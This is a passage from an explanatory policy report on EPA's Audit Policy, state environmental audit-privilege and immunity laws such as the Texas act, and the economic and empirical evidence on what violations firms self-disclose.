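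In their example, the regulator has a 30 percent chance of detecting a harm if the firm has audited and a 15 percent chance if it has not. Suppose the harm causes $30,000 of damage and the fine is $100,000. A firm that has audited expects to pay $30,000, the same as the damage, so it will make any repair that costs less than that. A firm that has not audited expects to pay only $15,000. This gives the firm too little reason to audit, because auditing doubles its expected fine for any harm it leaves unrepaired. Even if it audits and repairs the harm, it saves only $15,000 in expected fines compared with not auditing, while the public avoids $30,000 of damage.

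Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution is to fine firms more for not investigating. If the fine for firms that have not audited is $200,000, firms expect to pay $30,000 whether or not they audit. Auditing therefore doesn't reduce what a firm expects to pay, and the fine still deters violations. EPA instead reduces its ordinary fine and requires firms to disclose and correct their violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico would fine a firm less for having investigated even if it left the harm unrepaired.

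The difficulty is that a regulator can rarely observe how hard a firm looked. One clue is how the regulator caught the violation. Suppose it finds revealing documents in 70 percent of the cases it detects at firms that audited, but only 20 percent at firms that did not. It could then charge $40,000 where it finds such documents and $240,000 where it does not, and both kinds of firm would again expect to pay $30,000. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but its own probabilities require one and a third.)

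Disclosure is also evidence of self-auditing, because a firm must usually investigate before it has anything to disclose. But a firm might disclose its lesser harms in the hope that inspectors won't look for the worse ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico also considered an extra fine for any harm that the firm would have thought worth repairing had it known about it. This would require the regulator to know what repairs cost. All these schemes also require the regulator to estimate how much auditing raises the probability of detection. They suggested asking firms for evidence of this effect, since firms had complained about it, and testing different versions of the policy in different regions or industries.

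### Why inspections must continue

If every firm audited and disclosed, inspectors would find nothing new. But if inspections stopped, firms would lose their main reason to disclose. *Creating Incentives for Industry Self-Policing* (Friesen 2000) examines how this affects the supposed savings. It compares the total cost of self-auditing with that of relying on inspectors alone, including pollution damage, repairs, audits and inspections.

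Audits have an advantage in Friesen's model because they find every violation, while inspectors miss some. Self-auditing reduces the need for inspections, but the regulator must still inspect non-disclosing firms often enough to make auditing worthwhile (more than 11 percent of the time in the decision-tree example). Keeping up this threat can cost more than self-auditing is worth if audits are expensive, or if inspections are expensive compared with the damage that violations cause.

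Friesen (2006), in *The social welfare implications of industry self-auditing*, reached a similar conclusion. In Stafford's summary, the regulator does not inspect firms that disclose, but some firms do not audit and others correct their violations without telling anyone. Inspectors are therefore still needed, and may repeat some of the work firms have already done. Pfaff and Sanchirico compare the regulator to a peacetime army, which costs money even when it never fights, because the threat to use it must be believable.

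### Disclosure as a way to fewer inspections

The models so far treat a violation as a single event, but a regulator deals with the same firms for years and may treat them differently after they disclose. Stafford's 2008 model, which builds on earlier work by the economist Winston Harrington, allows for this. The regulator puts firms with good records in one group and firms with bad records in a target group, which it inspects more often. A firm moves to the target group if an inspector finds a violation. It may leave the target group after passing an inspection, and Stafford adds that it may also leave after disclosing a violation.

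Firms in this model can commit two kinds of violation. One is a deliberate failure to control pollution, which they cannot disclose for a reduced fine. The other is an accidental spill, which they discover only by auditing and can then disclose. In one example, the regulator inspects 5 percent of the good group and 25 percent of the target group in each period. A target firm that passes an inspection has a 20 percent chance of returning to the good group, but one that discloses a spill has an 80 percent chance as long as no inspector finds a deliberate violation.

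The prospect of fewer inspections leads some target firms to audit, clean up and disclose when the reduced fine alone would not. It can also make them control their pollution, because a disclosure does not help a firm if an inspector catches it violating deliberately. But other firms, which had controlled their pollution to stay out of the target group, stop doing so because disclosure now offers an easy way out of it. Each of these changes in pollution control occurs only within a fairly narrow range of costs. Nobody knows how many real firms fall within each range, so the model cannot show whether the policy improves the environment overall.

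In this model, firms in the good group never disclose if they have to pay anything, because they can clean up a spill quietly, after which inspectors cannot detect it, and they have no bad record to escape. Stafford therefore warns against judging a policy by its number of disclosures. A higher fine for undisclosed spills, for example, could lead to more audits and clean-ups but fewer disclosures. Stafford's 2007 study of actual hazardous waste facilities found that those that disclosed were less likely to be inspected afterwards.

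### Testing the theory in the laboratory

These predictions are hard to test on real firms because regulators seldom vary one part of a policy while holding the rest constant. *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2005) did this in an experiment with 180 students at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst. Each student chose the probability of an accident, between 5 and 95 percent. Riskier choices earned more money, but students faced a 60 percent chance of an audit and a $2.50 fine if the audit revealed an accident.

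All the students first played under these rules alone. They then played six more versions, in varying order, in which they could disclose an accident for a smaller fine. In three of these they learned for free whether an accident had occurred, and in the other three they had to pay $0.20 to find out, as a firm pays for an audit. The students had to decide whether to disclose before they knew if there had been an accident. Each version had three practice rounds and one round for real money.

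When discovery was free, the expected fine for an undisclosed accident was 60 percent of $2.50, or $1.50. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, a disclosure fine of $1.50 should therefore leave the number of accidents unchanged. When discovery costs money, a fine that high no longer persuades people to look, and Murphy and Stranlund calculated that the regulator would have to lower it to $0.97. But people who expect to pay only $0.97 for an accident have less reason to prevent one, so accidents should increase.

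The table gives the number of students who chose to disclose and the expected totals for all 180.

| Version | Fine if disclosed | Students disclosing | Accidents | Audits | Fines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No disclosure | – | – | 92 | 108 | 55 |
| Free discovery | $2.35 | 38 | 83 | 96 | 58 |
| Free discovery | $1.50 | 79 | 91 | 82 | 72 |
| Free discovery | $0.97 | 117 | 112 | 61 | 98 |
| Discovery costs $0.20 | $1.50 | 66 | 86 | 86 | 67 |
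| Discovery costs $0.20 | $0.97 | 94 | 99 | 73 | 83 |
| Discovery costs $0.20 | $0.60 | 134 | 119 | 51 | 109 |

Both predictions held. With free discovery and a $1.50 fine, accidents hardly changed and the regulator needed 24 percent fewer audits. With costly discovery and a $0.97 fine, audits fell by a third but accidents rose by about 7 percent, an increase that was barely statistically significant. Larger discounts brought more disclosures and more accidents in both sets of versions. The regulator imposed more fines in total but fewer for accidents it had to uncover itself, which are probably more expensive to prove.

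When disclosure fines were highest, accidents fell below the level in the version without disclosure, which the theory does not explain. This was partly because students who chose not to disclose took more care than before. Murphy and Stranlund suggest that merely offering the option to disclose may have changed how students saw the task. Practice may also have contributed, since every student played the version without disclosure first. The comparisons between different discounts are more reliable because the order of those versions varied.

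The experiments left out two features of EPA's policy that discourage carelessness, since students who disclosed did not have to repair any damage or give up what they had earned by taking risks. A large discount might therefore increase violations less among real firms than it did among the students. Real firms might also disclose less often, because few face anything close to a 60 percent chance of an audit.

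## The view that firms need secrecy and immunity as well

In the economic models, a firm that discloses a violation knows what it will pay. Many companies and state legislators argue that a firm can't be sure of this under EPA's policy, and that only a statute could give it enough certainty to look for violations.

### Why a lawyer might advise against looking

Suppose a company wonders whether chemicals have leaked from an old storage yard. No law requires it to test the soil, and a careful lawyer may well advise against doing so. If the tests reveal a violation, the company must pay for the clean-up. EPA might not reduce the penalty, and even if it did, the company could still owe whatever it gained by breaking the law, or face federal prosecution. The state could use what the company told EPA to bring its own case, and neighbours could sue with the test results as evidence.

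*Privilege by Design* (Hester, 2022) makes the fullest recent case for stronger protection. Hester, a law professor who has worked on audits and privilege disputes, argues that the exclusion for serious harm is so vague that it discourages the firms with the most serious reasons to audit from doing so. Hester also borrows the Supreme Court's 1981 remark about lawyers' confidential advice, that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all".

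EPA has generally kept its promise about audit reports, as Hester accepts, but another federal agency broke a similar one. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, used BP's own audits to identify violations at an Ohio refinery and in 2010 sought fines of up to $3 million. A judge within the agency's review system called this use of the audits a "blatant contravention" of OSHA's policy, but the case went ahead with reduced fines.

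Hester notes that 12 percent of companies in the 1995 Price Waterhouse survey reported similar experiences, saying regulators had taken enforcement action based on audit results the companies had volunteered. This is consistent with EPA's finding that it had never prosecuted a firm for a violation the firm had found in an audit and disclosed, because EPA had reviewed only its criminal cases and the survey also covered civil cases and state regulators.

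Fear of exposure can also make audits less useful. In *Deterrence vs. Cooperation and the Evolving Theory of Environmental Enforcement*, Rechtschaffen (1998) opposes the state laws but sets out their supporters' arguments. Supporters say that unprotected firms write vague reports that are hard to act on, and pay lawyers to supervise audits so that the results count as confidential legal advice. They add that regulators, who say they hardly ever use audit reports, would lose little by giving up the right to them.

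The same survey supports penalty relief more than secrecy. According to Rechtschaffen, two-thirds of the companies with audit programmes would have audited more if regulators waived penalties for the violations they found and disclosed. EPA already offers part of this relief, and a state could offer the rest without making any document confidential.

### The spread of state laws

Legislators in Arizona and Colorado nearly passed audit privileges in 1989 and 1990. Oregon enacted the first in 1993, and Rechtschaffen counted 23 states with privilege or immunity laws by the end of 1997. Alaska's legislature passed one over the governor's veto. Supporters could work from a model bill, the *Environmental Audit Privilege and Qualified Disclosure Act*, drafted by ALEC, a group that writes legislation for states to copy. The bill declares that environmental protection rests mainly on voluntary compliance,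 which regular self-evaluation achieves best.

Hester reports that 27 states have enacted such statutes. Idaho, Illinois, Montana and New Hampshire repealed theirs or let them expire, and Arizona's never took effect because the legislature did not fund it. That leaves 22 states on Hester's list with statutes in force as of 2022. Twenty have an audit privilege, usually combined with immunity, while New Jersey and Rhode Island have immunity alone. Oklahoma protects audits by regulation, and Hester cites a 2021 report that Louisiana had also joined these states. Another 19 states have policies, some of them close to EPA's.

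### How the Texas act works

The *Texas Environmental, Health, and Safety Audit Privilege Act* (2017) is the current version of a law first passed in 1995. It makes audit reports privileged in civil lawsuits and administrative proceedings, and bars state inspectors from asking to see them.

The act defines the report much more broadly than EPA does. Its definition includes interviews, field notes, photographs and laboratory results if the firm collected them mainly for the audit. An auditor who saw a violation may testify about what happened, but nobody can compel the auditor to discuss the privileged parts of the audit. The firm can show the report to a lender, an insurer or a possible buyer under a confidentiality agreement without losing the privilege.

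The privilege does not cover information that the law requires a firm to collect or report, or anything a regulator learns independently. A judge can also examine the report privately and order the firm to release part of it if the firm claimed the privilege for a fraudulent purpose, or if the report shows a violation that the firm did not promptly and diligently try to correct. In general, a firm must try to correct the violations it finds to keep its audit secret, but it does not have to tell the regulator about them.

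To receive immunity, the firm must first notify the state of the planned audit, specifying the facility, start date and general scope. It normally has six months to finish the audit. It must disclose each violation promptly by certified mail, before the state detects it or begins investigating. It must also cooperate and correct the violation within a reasonable time. De La Cruz (2020), an official of the state's environmental regulator, explains in the presentation *Texas Environmental, Health, and Safety Audit Privilege Act* that the regulator usually allows up to six months to correct a violation. The notices and disclosures are public, but the audit report is not.

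A firm that meets these terms is immune from civil and administrative penalties, including, in most cases, any charge for economic benefit. The factory in the earlier example would owe EPA $30,000 after a full waiver. If only Texas were enforcing the law, the factory would owe nothing, unless the $30,000 was a substantial benefit that gave it a clear advantage over competitors. The firm can assert its immunity in court, and once it shows that its disclosure appears to meet the conditions, the state must usually prove otherwise.

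The act denies immunity for knowing violations and for reckless ones that caused substantial injury or off-site harm. It also excludes any violation that injured someone, caused substantial off-site harm or created an imminent and substantial risk of either. A firm loses immunity if it repeatedly commits significant violations without trying to comply. These limits resemble EPA's, so a Texas company with a dangerous leak would face much of the same uncertainty about penalties as the company with the storage yard, and its main extra protection would be the privilege.

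Firms use the act heavily. De La Cruz gives these totals for fiscal years 2014 to 2020:

| Fiscal year | Notices of planned audits | Disclosures of violations |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2014 | 1,256 | 548 |
| 2015 | 966 | 895 |
| 2016 | 2,724 | 1,191 |
| 2017 | 2,142 | 2,131 |
| 2018 | 1,330 | 1,339 |
| 2019 | 2,421 | 839 |
| 2020 | 2,439 | 1,875 |

From 2016 to 2020, Texas received more disclosures each year than EPA's portal received from the whole country. This comparison somewhat overstates Texas's lead, because the state urges firms to send several disclosures during an audit instead of waiting until the end. De La Cruz attributes the growth mainly to audits at oil and gas sites and at quarries and similar operations, and notes that the trend followed oil and gas production. Texas received only 42 disclosures under the act in its first year, so the law alone does not explain the later numbers.

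The two programmes also cover different violations. Texas can grant immunity only under laws it has authority to enforce. De La Cruz lists EPCRA, the subject of about half of all disclosures to EPA, among those it cannot enforce. A chemical plant with a missing EPCRA report and a faulty air permit might therefore have to use both programmes. If it also discloses the permit violation to EPA, it may endanger its state privilege, as Hester warns.

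In its *Annual Enforcement Report* (2025), the state regulator, TCEQ, credits these self-audits with enhancing its compliance efforts. Officials in other states have also defended their laws. Hartman's *Environmental Audits* quotes Patty Shwayder, a Colorado official, who told EPA to "get past that philosophy and theology" because her state's law was working. But Rechtschaffen reports that Colorado's law had produced only 23 disclosures in three years.

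### EPA's objections

In its 2000 policy, EPA objected to privilege because an audit may contain information that enforcers and injured neighbours need, such as why a violation happened, how much harm it did and what would prevent another. EPA also thought secrecy would undermine public trust in firms that police themselves. It objected to immunity because federal law requires states to be able to impose penalties that fit the seriousness of a violation.

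Rechtschaffen describes three disputes in which companies tried to use these laws against local residents. One was in Texas, where Browning-Ferris successfully withheld two audits from people seeking evidence that its landfill had contaminated groundwater. Another was in Arkansas, where the El Dorado Chemical Company tried to withhold information from residents who had sued over respiratory illness.

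In Ohio, Waste Management tried to withhold documents about its Cincinnati landfill and recover some it had already released. It failed because the state's privilege law had not yet taken effect. The documents showed a pattern of toxic gas emissions, and community groups used them to persuade regulators to order the company to limit the emissions.

Supporters of privilege reply that firms would never create much of this evidence without it. Hester makes this argument but concedes that it is extremely difficult to prove. The argument does not fit the Ohio case, because the company had created the documents before the privilege took effect. It is more plausible for firms like the one with the storage yard, which can avoid creating evidence by not testing.

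Privilege can also make enforcement slower and more expensive. If a case involves company documents, the two sides may first have to argue about which ones the court can consider. The Texas act allows a party to appeal the judge's ruling on that question before the main case is over, but it also allows fines of up to $10,000 for anyone who knowingly claims the privilege for information that isn't covered.

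### The threat to take over state programmes

A state may run a federal programme on EPA's behalf only if it has adequate power to enforce it. EPA pressed its objections by warning several states that they might lose this authority because of their audit laws. Citizens' groups in Colorado, Idaho, Michigan, Ohio and Texas petitioned EPA to withdraw parts of their states' authority. A Colorado official accused the agency of waging a "holy war", and some of its critics called the tactic "delegation blackmail".

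In February 1997, Herman, Perciasepe and colleagues, senior EPA officials, sent the agency's regional offices a statement of principles for judging state programmes. As Rechtschaffen summarises it, a state had to remain able to:

- order a firm to stop and correct any violation
- impose civil penalties for repeat violations, serious harm, imminent danger, breaches of orders and significant economic benefit
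- punish knowing and wilful crimes
- obtain the information it needed to identify violations and crimes.

The state also could not interfere with the public's right to information about a facility's compliance.

Texas amended its act that year. De La Cruz reports that the legislature removed the references to criminal proceedings and penalties, and limited the act more explicitly to state law. The changes did not significantly affect how the state ran the programme. Other states also revised their laws, and by 2002 EPA's web page *Audit Privilege and Immunity Laws* linked to a list of which laws had been "corrected". According to Hester, EPA never withdrew a state's authority because of its audit law. Doing so would have been costly, since states carried out nearly 90 percent of all enforcement actions.

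The compromise left EPA free to penalise a firm that its state had excused. Supporters of the state laws blamed this risk for the low number of early disclosures. The risk was probably small for most firms, although a cautious lawyer would still mention it. In fiscal 1994 and 1995, EPA followed a state's action with its own case only 18 times, or in about 0.1 percent of state enforcement actions. It has also said that it will generally defer to a state's reduced penalties if the state's policy meets the federal minimum.

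### Privilege in the federal courts

A state privilege is much less useful if a federal court will not recognise it. In *United States v. Dexter Corp.* (1990), a federal court in Connecticut refused to create a privilege for environmental audits, reasoning that it would impede EPA's enforcement of the Clean Water Act. By 2000, according to EPA, federal courts had unanimously refused to recognise an audit privilege in government investigations.

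The state laws, passed after *Dexter*, have not settled the matter in firms' favour. *Scope of Privilege for Environmental Compliance Audits*, a note by the law firm Adams and Reese, describes a Clean Air Act case in which the defendants claimed that the Texas act protected their emissions tests and parts of their permit documents. The court accepted that the privilege existed under state law but held that it did not apply in federal court, relying heavily on EPA's opposition to such privileges.

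Hester thinks that federal courts should now recognise a privilege for environmental audits. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for conversations between psychotherapists and patients, partly because all fifty states already had one. Hester argues that there is a similar consensus on environmental audits, because 46 states now protect them in some way. However, many of these states only reduce penalties or limit when regulators will ask for a report. Their policies show at most that states agree firms should get some credit for auditing, not that courts should keep audits secret.

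### The scholarly dispute and the missing evidence

Legal scholars have also disagreed about how privilege affects a firm's conduct. Pfaff and Sanchirico summarise a 1996 article in which Dana argued that audit privileges would weaken firms' incentives to prevent and correct violations. A firm has less reason to prevent a leak if secrecy makes it less likely to pay for the damage. Rechtschaffen similarly objects that privilege and immunity laws both let a firm wait for an audit before it complies. The Texas act limits this by denying immunity for deliberate violations and withdrawing the privilege from firms that do not try to correct what they find, but a merely careless firm can still benefit.

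Orts and Murray proposed a more limited privilege in 1997. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, it would cover only firms that audited under a disclosure system supervised by EPA, and these firms would also receive reduced fines. This answers part of EPA's objection, because the agency would learn of violations even though the audit could not be used in court. The proposal would not help neighbours who needed the audit to prove what had harmed them.

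Rechtschaffen proposed the opposite of secrecy, which was to require publicly traded companies to conduct audits and publish the results. Companies could no longer avoid learning about problems by not auditing, and investors and neighbours would see the findings. Rechtschaffen acknowledged that such a rule was unlikely to pass soon. The rule would also give firms a reason to make their audits as narrow as the law allowed, unless regulators checked the quality of the audits.

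To test which camp is right, researchers would need to compare similar facilities in states with privilege, immunity, both or neither, before and after the laws took effect. Protected firms should audit more and correct more violations if industry is right, and commit more violations or leave more of them uncorrected if Dana is right. Counting disclosures tests immunity better than privilege, since a firm with only a privilege may correct a violation without telling anyone. Hester concedes that comprehensive data are lacking and proposes a field experiment. The comparisons made so far suggest that immunity, unlike privilege, is associated with more disclosure.

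## The objection that firms disclose only minor violations

EPA has often cited the number of disclosures as proof that its policy works. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that firms mostly disclosed missing paperwork, while EPA's ordinary enforcement in the same years dealt far more often with pollution and permits.

### Disclosed violations and ordinary cases

EPA gave Pfaff and Sanchirico the files of 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, which covered about 3,400 violations. They sorted the violations into the types EPA uses in its ordinary enforcement, such as failure to report, discharge without a permit and excess emissions. They compared these violations with about 19,700 in EPA's administrative cases and 1,600 in its civil court cases from the same period.

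Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations but only 17 percent of the ordinary ones. One section of EPCRA, which requires firms to notify the authorities if they hold extremely hazardous substances, accounted for 58 percent of the disclosed violations and almost none of the others. Firms almost never disclosed violations of the Clean Water Act's ban on discharging pollutants without authorisation, which was the provision they most often broke in administrative cases. The criminologist Paul Stretesky later found a similar pattern.

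Three of the 137 cases contained 1,493 of the violations, which could distort these figures. But reporting failures still made up more than 70 percent when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case. EPA's records also gave no type for more than 4,000 ordinary violations. Even if all of these were reporting failures, the share in ordinary cases would rise only to about 35 percent.

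### Fines as a measure of severity

A reporting violation can be more serious than an emissions violation. Failing to tell the fire department about a large store of poison, for example, may be worse than a slow leak of something fairly harmless. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore used fines to compare the severity of both kinds of violation. For disclosed violations, they used the fine EPA proposed under its ordinary rules, before any discount, because the discount would have made every disclosed violation look trivial.

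| Law | Mean fine per disclosed violation | Mean fine per violation in administrative cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| All laws | $5,674 | $17,800 |
| EPCRA | $6,825 | $13,847 |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | $9,672 | $40,522 |
| Hazardous waste law | $468 | $20,537 |
| Pesticide law | $5,000 | $10,055 |
| Clean Water Act | $1,320 | $12,912 |
| Clean Air Act | $49,658 | $14,121 |

In the civil court cases, the mean was $527,236. The Clean Air Act is the one exception in the table, but its figure is based on only four disclosed violations. Disclosed violations also received higher fines under two sections of EPCRA that require firms to report their chemical inventories.

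The fines are weaker evidence for the sceptics than the types of violation are. A fine is an imperfect measure of harm, because the economic-benefit part reflects what the firm saved and the gravity-based part depends on such things as the size of the violator. The means may also exaggerate the difference between typical cases, because a few very large fines raised the average for administrative cases. About half of the ordinary cases had no recorded fine, although Pfaff and Sanchirico report that counting these as zero would not change their conclusion. But the figures for ordinary cases appear to be the fines EPA finally assessed, which negotiation often lowers, so the real gap could be larger.

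### The GTE case

The telephone company GTE had batteries and diesel generators at its sites to keep its network running during power cuts. The batteries contained sulphuric acid, which firms must report under EPCRA if they hold enough of it. GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 sites. Of these, 511 were failures to notify the authorities about batteries at 229 sites, and the other 89 were failures to prepare plans for preventing diesel spills. Pfaff and Sanchirico suspected that EPA had counted each unreported battery as a separate violation.

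EPA waived $2.38 million in gravity-based penalties and required GTE to pay $52,264 for the economic benefit of its violations. EPA (1997) proposed the maximum fine of $125,000 for the missing diesel plans, then proposed to settle for $16,708. GTE paid about $35,000 for the battery violations, according to FindLaw's *Communications Companies Fined by EPA For Failing To File Reports*.

Other telephone companies followed. EPA (2000) reported that it settled with 17 of them in 1999 over more than 2,000 violations at more than 600 facilities. It waived over $6 million in penalties and collected $178,727, or less than $90 per violation. MCI WorldCom, which EPA investigated for 15 months, paid $625,000 for 216 violations, or almost $2,900 each. The two sets of violations are not quite comparable, because many of MCI WorldCom's concerned air permits for generators, but the difference in penalties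 gave other companies a good reason to disclose before EPA investigated them.

The pattern continued well after the 1990s. Verizon Wireless audited more than 25,000 facilities and paid $468,600 for violations at 655 of them, according to Wastewater Digest's *Verizon Wireless Voluntarily Discloses Environmental Violations* (2009). EPA's *Cingular Wireless and New Cingular Wireless Audit Policy Settlement* (2012) describes an agreement over unreported sulphuric acid, diesel and lead at 642 sites.

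### Why the make-up of the fine matters

Pfaff and Sanchirico offer a simple explanation for why firms disclose paperwork. Let F be the total fine, x the share of it that is gravity-based, and p the detection probability. A firm that discloses and gets the full waiver pays only the economic benefit, F(1 − x). A firm that stays silent expects to pay pF. If it cares only about its average costs, it discloses when

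pF > F(1 − x), or x > 1 − p.

A firm discloses when the gravity-based share of the fine exceeds the firm's chance of going undetected, however large the fine is.

The gravity-based penalty was 98 percent of GTE's fine, so GTE had reason to disclose even if it thought EPA had only about a 2 percent chance of finding out. If the gravity-based penalty is one-third of the fine, a firm has reason to disclose only if it thinks its chance of being caught is above two-thirds.

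The gravity-based (punitive) share of the fine is probably large for reporting violations, because a firm saves little by not filing a form compared with what it saves by not buying pollution equipment. EPA's penalty rules also require the punitive amount to be more than trivial, and some of the factors that determine it, such as the violator's size, do not shrink when the violation is less serious. The punitive amount for a minor violation can therefore be large compared with what the firm saved.

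One respondent in EPA's *Audit Policy User's Survey Results* fits this explanation well. It had broken EPCRA's reporting rules at a plant that had never had a federal EPCRA audit, and thought it had a good chance of not being caught. It wanted to comply, but said that reporting the violation might have been too expensive without a guaranteed reduction in the fine.

There is little evidence beyond GTE's case. Pfaff and Sanchirico knew the economic benefit in only seven other cases. In five it was 2 percent of the fine or less, and in the other two it was about one-third and two-thirds of the fine. Under the formula, the firm in the two-thirds case should have disclosed only if it thought its chance of being caught was about two in three or higher. It did disclose, so it may have thought its chance was that high, or it may have had reasons that the formula omits.

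The formula also omits the cost of correcting the violation, which makes disclosing serious pollution even less attractive. EPA's *Enhancing Environmental Outcomes From Audit Policy Disclosures Through Tailored Incentives* (2007) gives the example of a factory that installs a $1 million wastewater plant three years late. The factory saves about $236,000 by delaying the purchase and another $200,000 in running costs, for an economic benefit of $436,000. Suppose EPA adds a gravity-based penalty of $218,000, which makes the total fine $654,000:

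| | If the firm discloses | If EPA catches the firm | Detection probability needed for disclosure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine alone | $436,000 | $654,000 | 67% |
| Fine and new plant | $1,436,000 | $1,654,000 | 87% |

GTE had to file forms and write spill plans, which cost far less than a wastewater plant.

EPA conceded in the same notice that the economic benefit it can collect may be large enough to discourage disclosure, especially when a violation has lasted for years and would cost millions of dollars to correct. But Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) reports that EPA had sought the economic benefit in less than 1 percent of disclosures. This may be because EPA is more lenient than firms fear, or because firms seldom disclose violations that saved them much money. Pfaff and Sanchirico's formula predicts the second explanation.

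### Other possible explanations

Firms may disclose mostly minor violations for reasons other than the make-up of the fine. Companies often complain that EPA's offer is too small. If so, that would explain why few firms disclose, but not why those that do mostly report missing paperwork.

Some firms may disclose minor violations to distract EPA from serious ones, hoping that disclosing several hundred reporting violations will satisfy the regulator and make an inspection less likely. Pfaff and Sanchirico asked EPA staff about this and got no clear answer. Stafford found that disclosers faced fewer inspections afterwards, so the tactic could work, but this does not show that firms use it. Distraction is also a poor explanation for the telephone companies' disclosures, since those companies probably had few major emissions to hide. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested a test in which EPA would promise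 firms in some areas that disclosing would not affect their chance of inspection. If firms there disclosed fewer minor violations, distraction would be a likely motive.

Violations of reporting rules may also be cheaper to find. A company can compare a list of its batteries with a list of the forms it has filed, whereas Occidental had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks. Pfaff and Sanchirico had no data on these costs. The explanation is plausible, and if it is right, a larger discount might not be enough unless it also covered the cost of the search.

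Lawsuits may discourage firms from disclosing pollution in particular. Pfaff and Sanchirico thought that private groups generally could not sue over a reporting violation that the firm had disclosed and corrected. If a firm discloses an illegal discharge into a river, the people it harmed have a better chance of recovering damages, even after the discharge stops, and the firm may fear those damages more than the fine. This gives some support to the companies that want audit privilege, but it also means that the privilege would matter most where neighbours had been harmed.

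Firms may also correct serious violations without telling EPA, as some do in Stafford's model. Pfaff and Sanchirico thought that many audits probably went undisclosed. This possibility weakens the claim that firms audit only their paperwork, but it doesn't show that they audit more than that, because nobody knows how often firms correct serious violations without disclosing them.

### The value of correcting paperwork

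Local officials rely on chemical reports to plan for emergencies, and firefighters need to know whether a burning building contains acid or fuel. After their audits, the 17 telephone companies told emergency planners about more than a million pounds of diesel, 482,000 pounds of sulphuric acid and 410,000 pounds of lead. They also prepared spill plans for 156 facilities. These reports and plans help people prepare for accidents, but correcting a missing report does not by itself reduce pollution.

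Minor disclosures could also either save inspectors' time for serious violations or use it up. Pfaff and Sanchirico compare EPA to a prosecutor who has less time for major crimes because he has to deal with every minor confession. EPA has processed most EPCRA disclosures automatically since 2015, which has probably reduced this problem.

Some firms have disclosed violations more serious than a late form. SEJournal, the magazine of the Society of Environmental Journalists, described two in 2008, both involving products on the market. Syngenta Seeds paid $1,517,875 for selling seed corn that contained an unregistered genetically engineered pesticide. Infineum, which had made and imported unapproved chemicals, paid $950,000, less than half of the $2,201,500 that EPA first sought.

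The largest settlement in the policy's first 15 years did involve pollution. A multinational manufacturer of polymer fibres audited 12 facilities it had acquired in 2004 and disclosed more than 680 violations, including violations of air, water and hazardous waste rules. It agreed to pay a $1.7 million penalty and spend up to an estimated $500 million on corrections. Cases like this show that firms will sometimes disclose violations that are expensive to correct. But the manufacturer had recently bought the plants, and EPA came to think that new owners were more willing to disclose.

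### The New Owner policy

By 2007, EPA largely agreed with the sceptics that more than half of disclosures concerned reporting violations, and that correcting these might not reduce pollution much. It wanted more disclosures of violations whose correction would reduce pollution, and thought firms that had just bought a facility were the most likely to make them. Such a firm may already be assessing the plant and have money to improve it. It also did not cause the violations, so EPA thought it unfair to charge the firm for everything the previous owner had saved by not complying. EPA had recently signed audit agreements with several companies after mergers or acquisitions worth more than $1 billion.

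EPA introduced the resulting policy on August 1, 2008 (EPA, 2008). It applies only if the violation began under the previous owner. The buyer must not have been responsible for environmental compliance at the facility before the sale. Neither the buyer nor the seller can have held the largest ownership share in the other, and they cannot have had the same parent company. Otherwise, a company could sell a polluting plant to its own subsidiary and claim relief.

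The buyer has nine months after the sale to disclose violations or sign an audit agreement. An agreement specifies which facilities and laws the audit will cover and when the buyer will disclose its findings, so the usual 21-day limit does not apply. Without an agreement, the buyer must disclose each violation within 21 days of discovering it or 45 days of the sale, whichever is later. EPA also accepts disclosures of some violations that would normally fail the voluntary discovery condition, such as air violations disclosed before the buyer's first yearly certification under Title V.

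*Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025) explains the most important change, which is that EPA may waive new owners' penalty for the economic benefit of delayed spending. In the wastewater example, this would remove from the penalty the $236,000 the factory gained by delaying its purchase. Even if EPA still collected the $200,000 in running costs, the probability of detection needed to make disclosure worthwhile would fall from 67 percent to 31 percent. Once the cost of the plant is included, it would fall only from 87 percent to 73 percent. The waiver can therefore make disclosure much cheaper, but it has less effect when the violation is expensive to correct.

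EPA recognised that these terms might lead an owner to postpone compliance and sell the plant instead, or a buyer to investigate less before the sale. It also recognised that the waiver could be a windfall for a buyer that knew about the violations, because that buyer may already have paid less for the plant.

The policy for new owners could in principle test Pfaff and Sanchirico's explanation, because it reduces the part of the fine that recovers the economic benefit of a violation but does not protect firms from lawsuits. If new owners disclosed many more emissions violations than other firms, that would suggest that the make-up of the fine has an important effect on what firms disclose. But the result would not be conclusive, because new owners also differ in other ways, such as having less reason to protect the previous managers.

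Evidence of the policy's results is limited. The fibre manufacturer is the most impressive example, but EPA's experience with that company helped to shape the policy, so the case is not evidence that the new terms brought firms forward. In 2018, EPA was developing a version for Clean Air Act violations in the oil and gas industry, beginning with exploration and production sites. These sites were a promising place to look for real emissions, but the programme was still in development, so there was no evidence yet of whether firms would disclose them under it. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) counts 538 voluntary disclosures and new-owner audit agreements combined for fiscal 2025, covering 957 facilities. The total does not show how many came from new owners or how much pollution they prevented.

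### What firms have disclosed more recently

EPA has published a breakdown of the violations that firms disclosed through its portal from fiscal 2016 to 2020. The table compares it with Pfaff and Sanchirico's figures for the 1990s. Superfund is the law on cleaning up contaminated sites.

| Law | Disclosed, 1994–1999 | Disclosed through the portal, 2016–2020 | Administrative cases, 1994–1999 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
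| EPCRA | 72.2% | 55.3% | 10.6% |
| Clean Air Act | 0.2% | 17.0% | 11.1% |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | 6.8% | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| Pesticide law | 4.7% | 8.1% | 8.0% |
| Hazardous waste law | 9.4% | 3.5% | 13.3% |
| Clean Water Act and Superfund | 6.7% | 3.4% | 34.0% |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | 0.0% | – | 15.0% |

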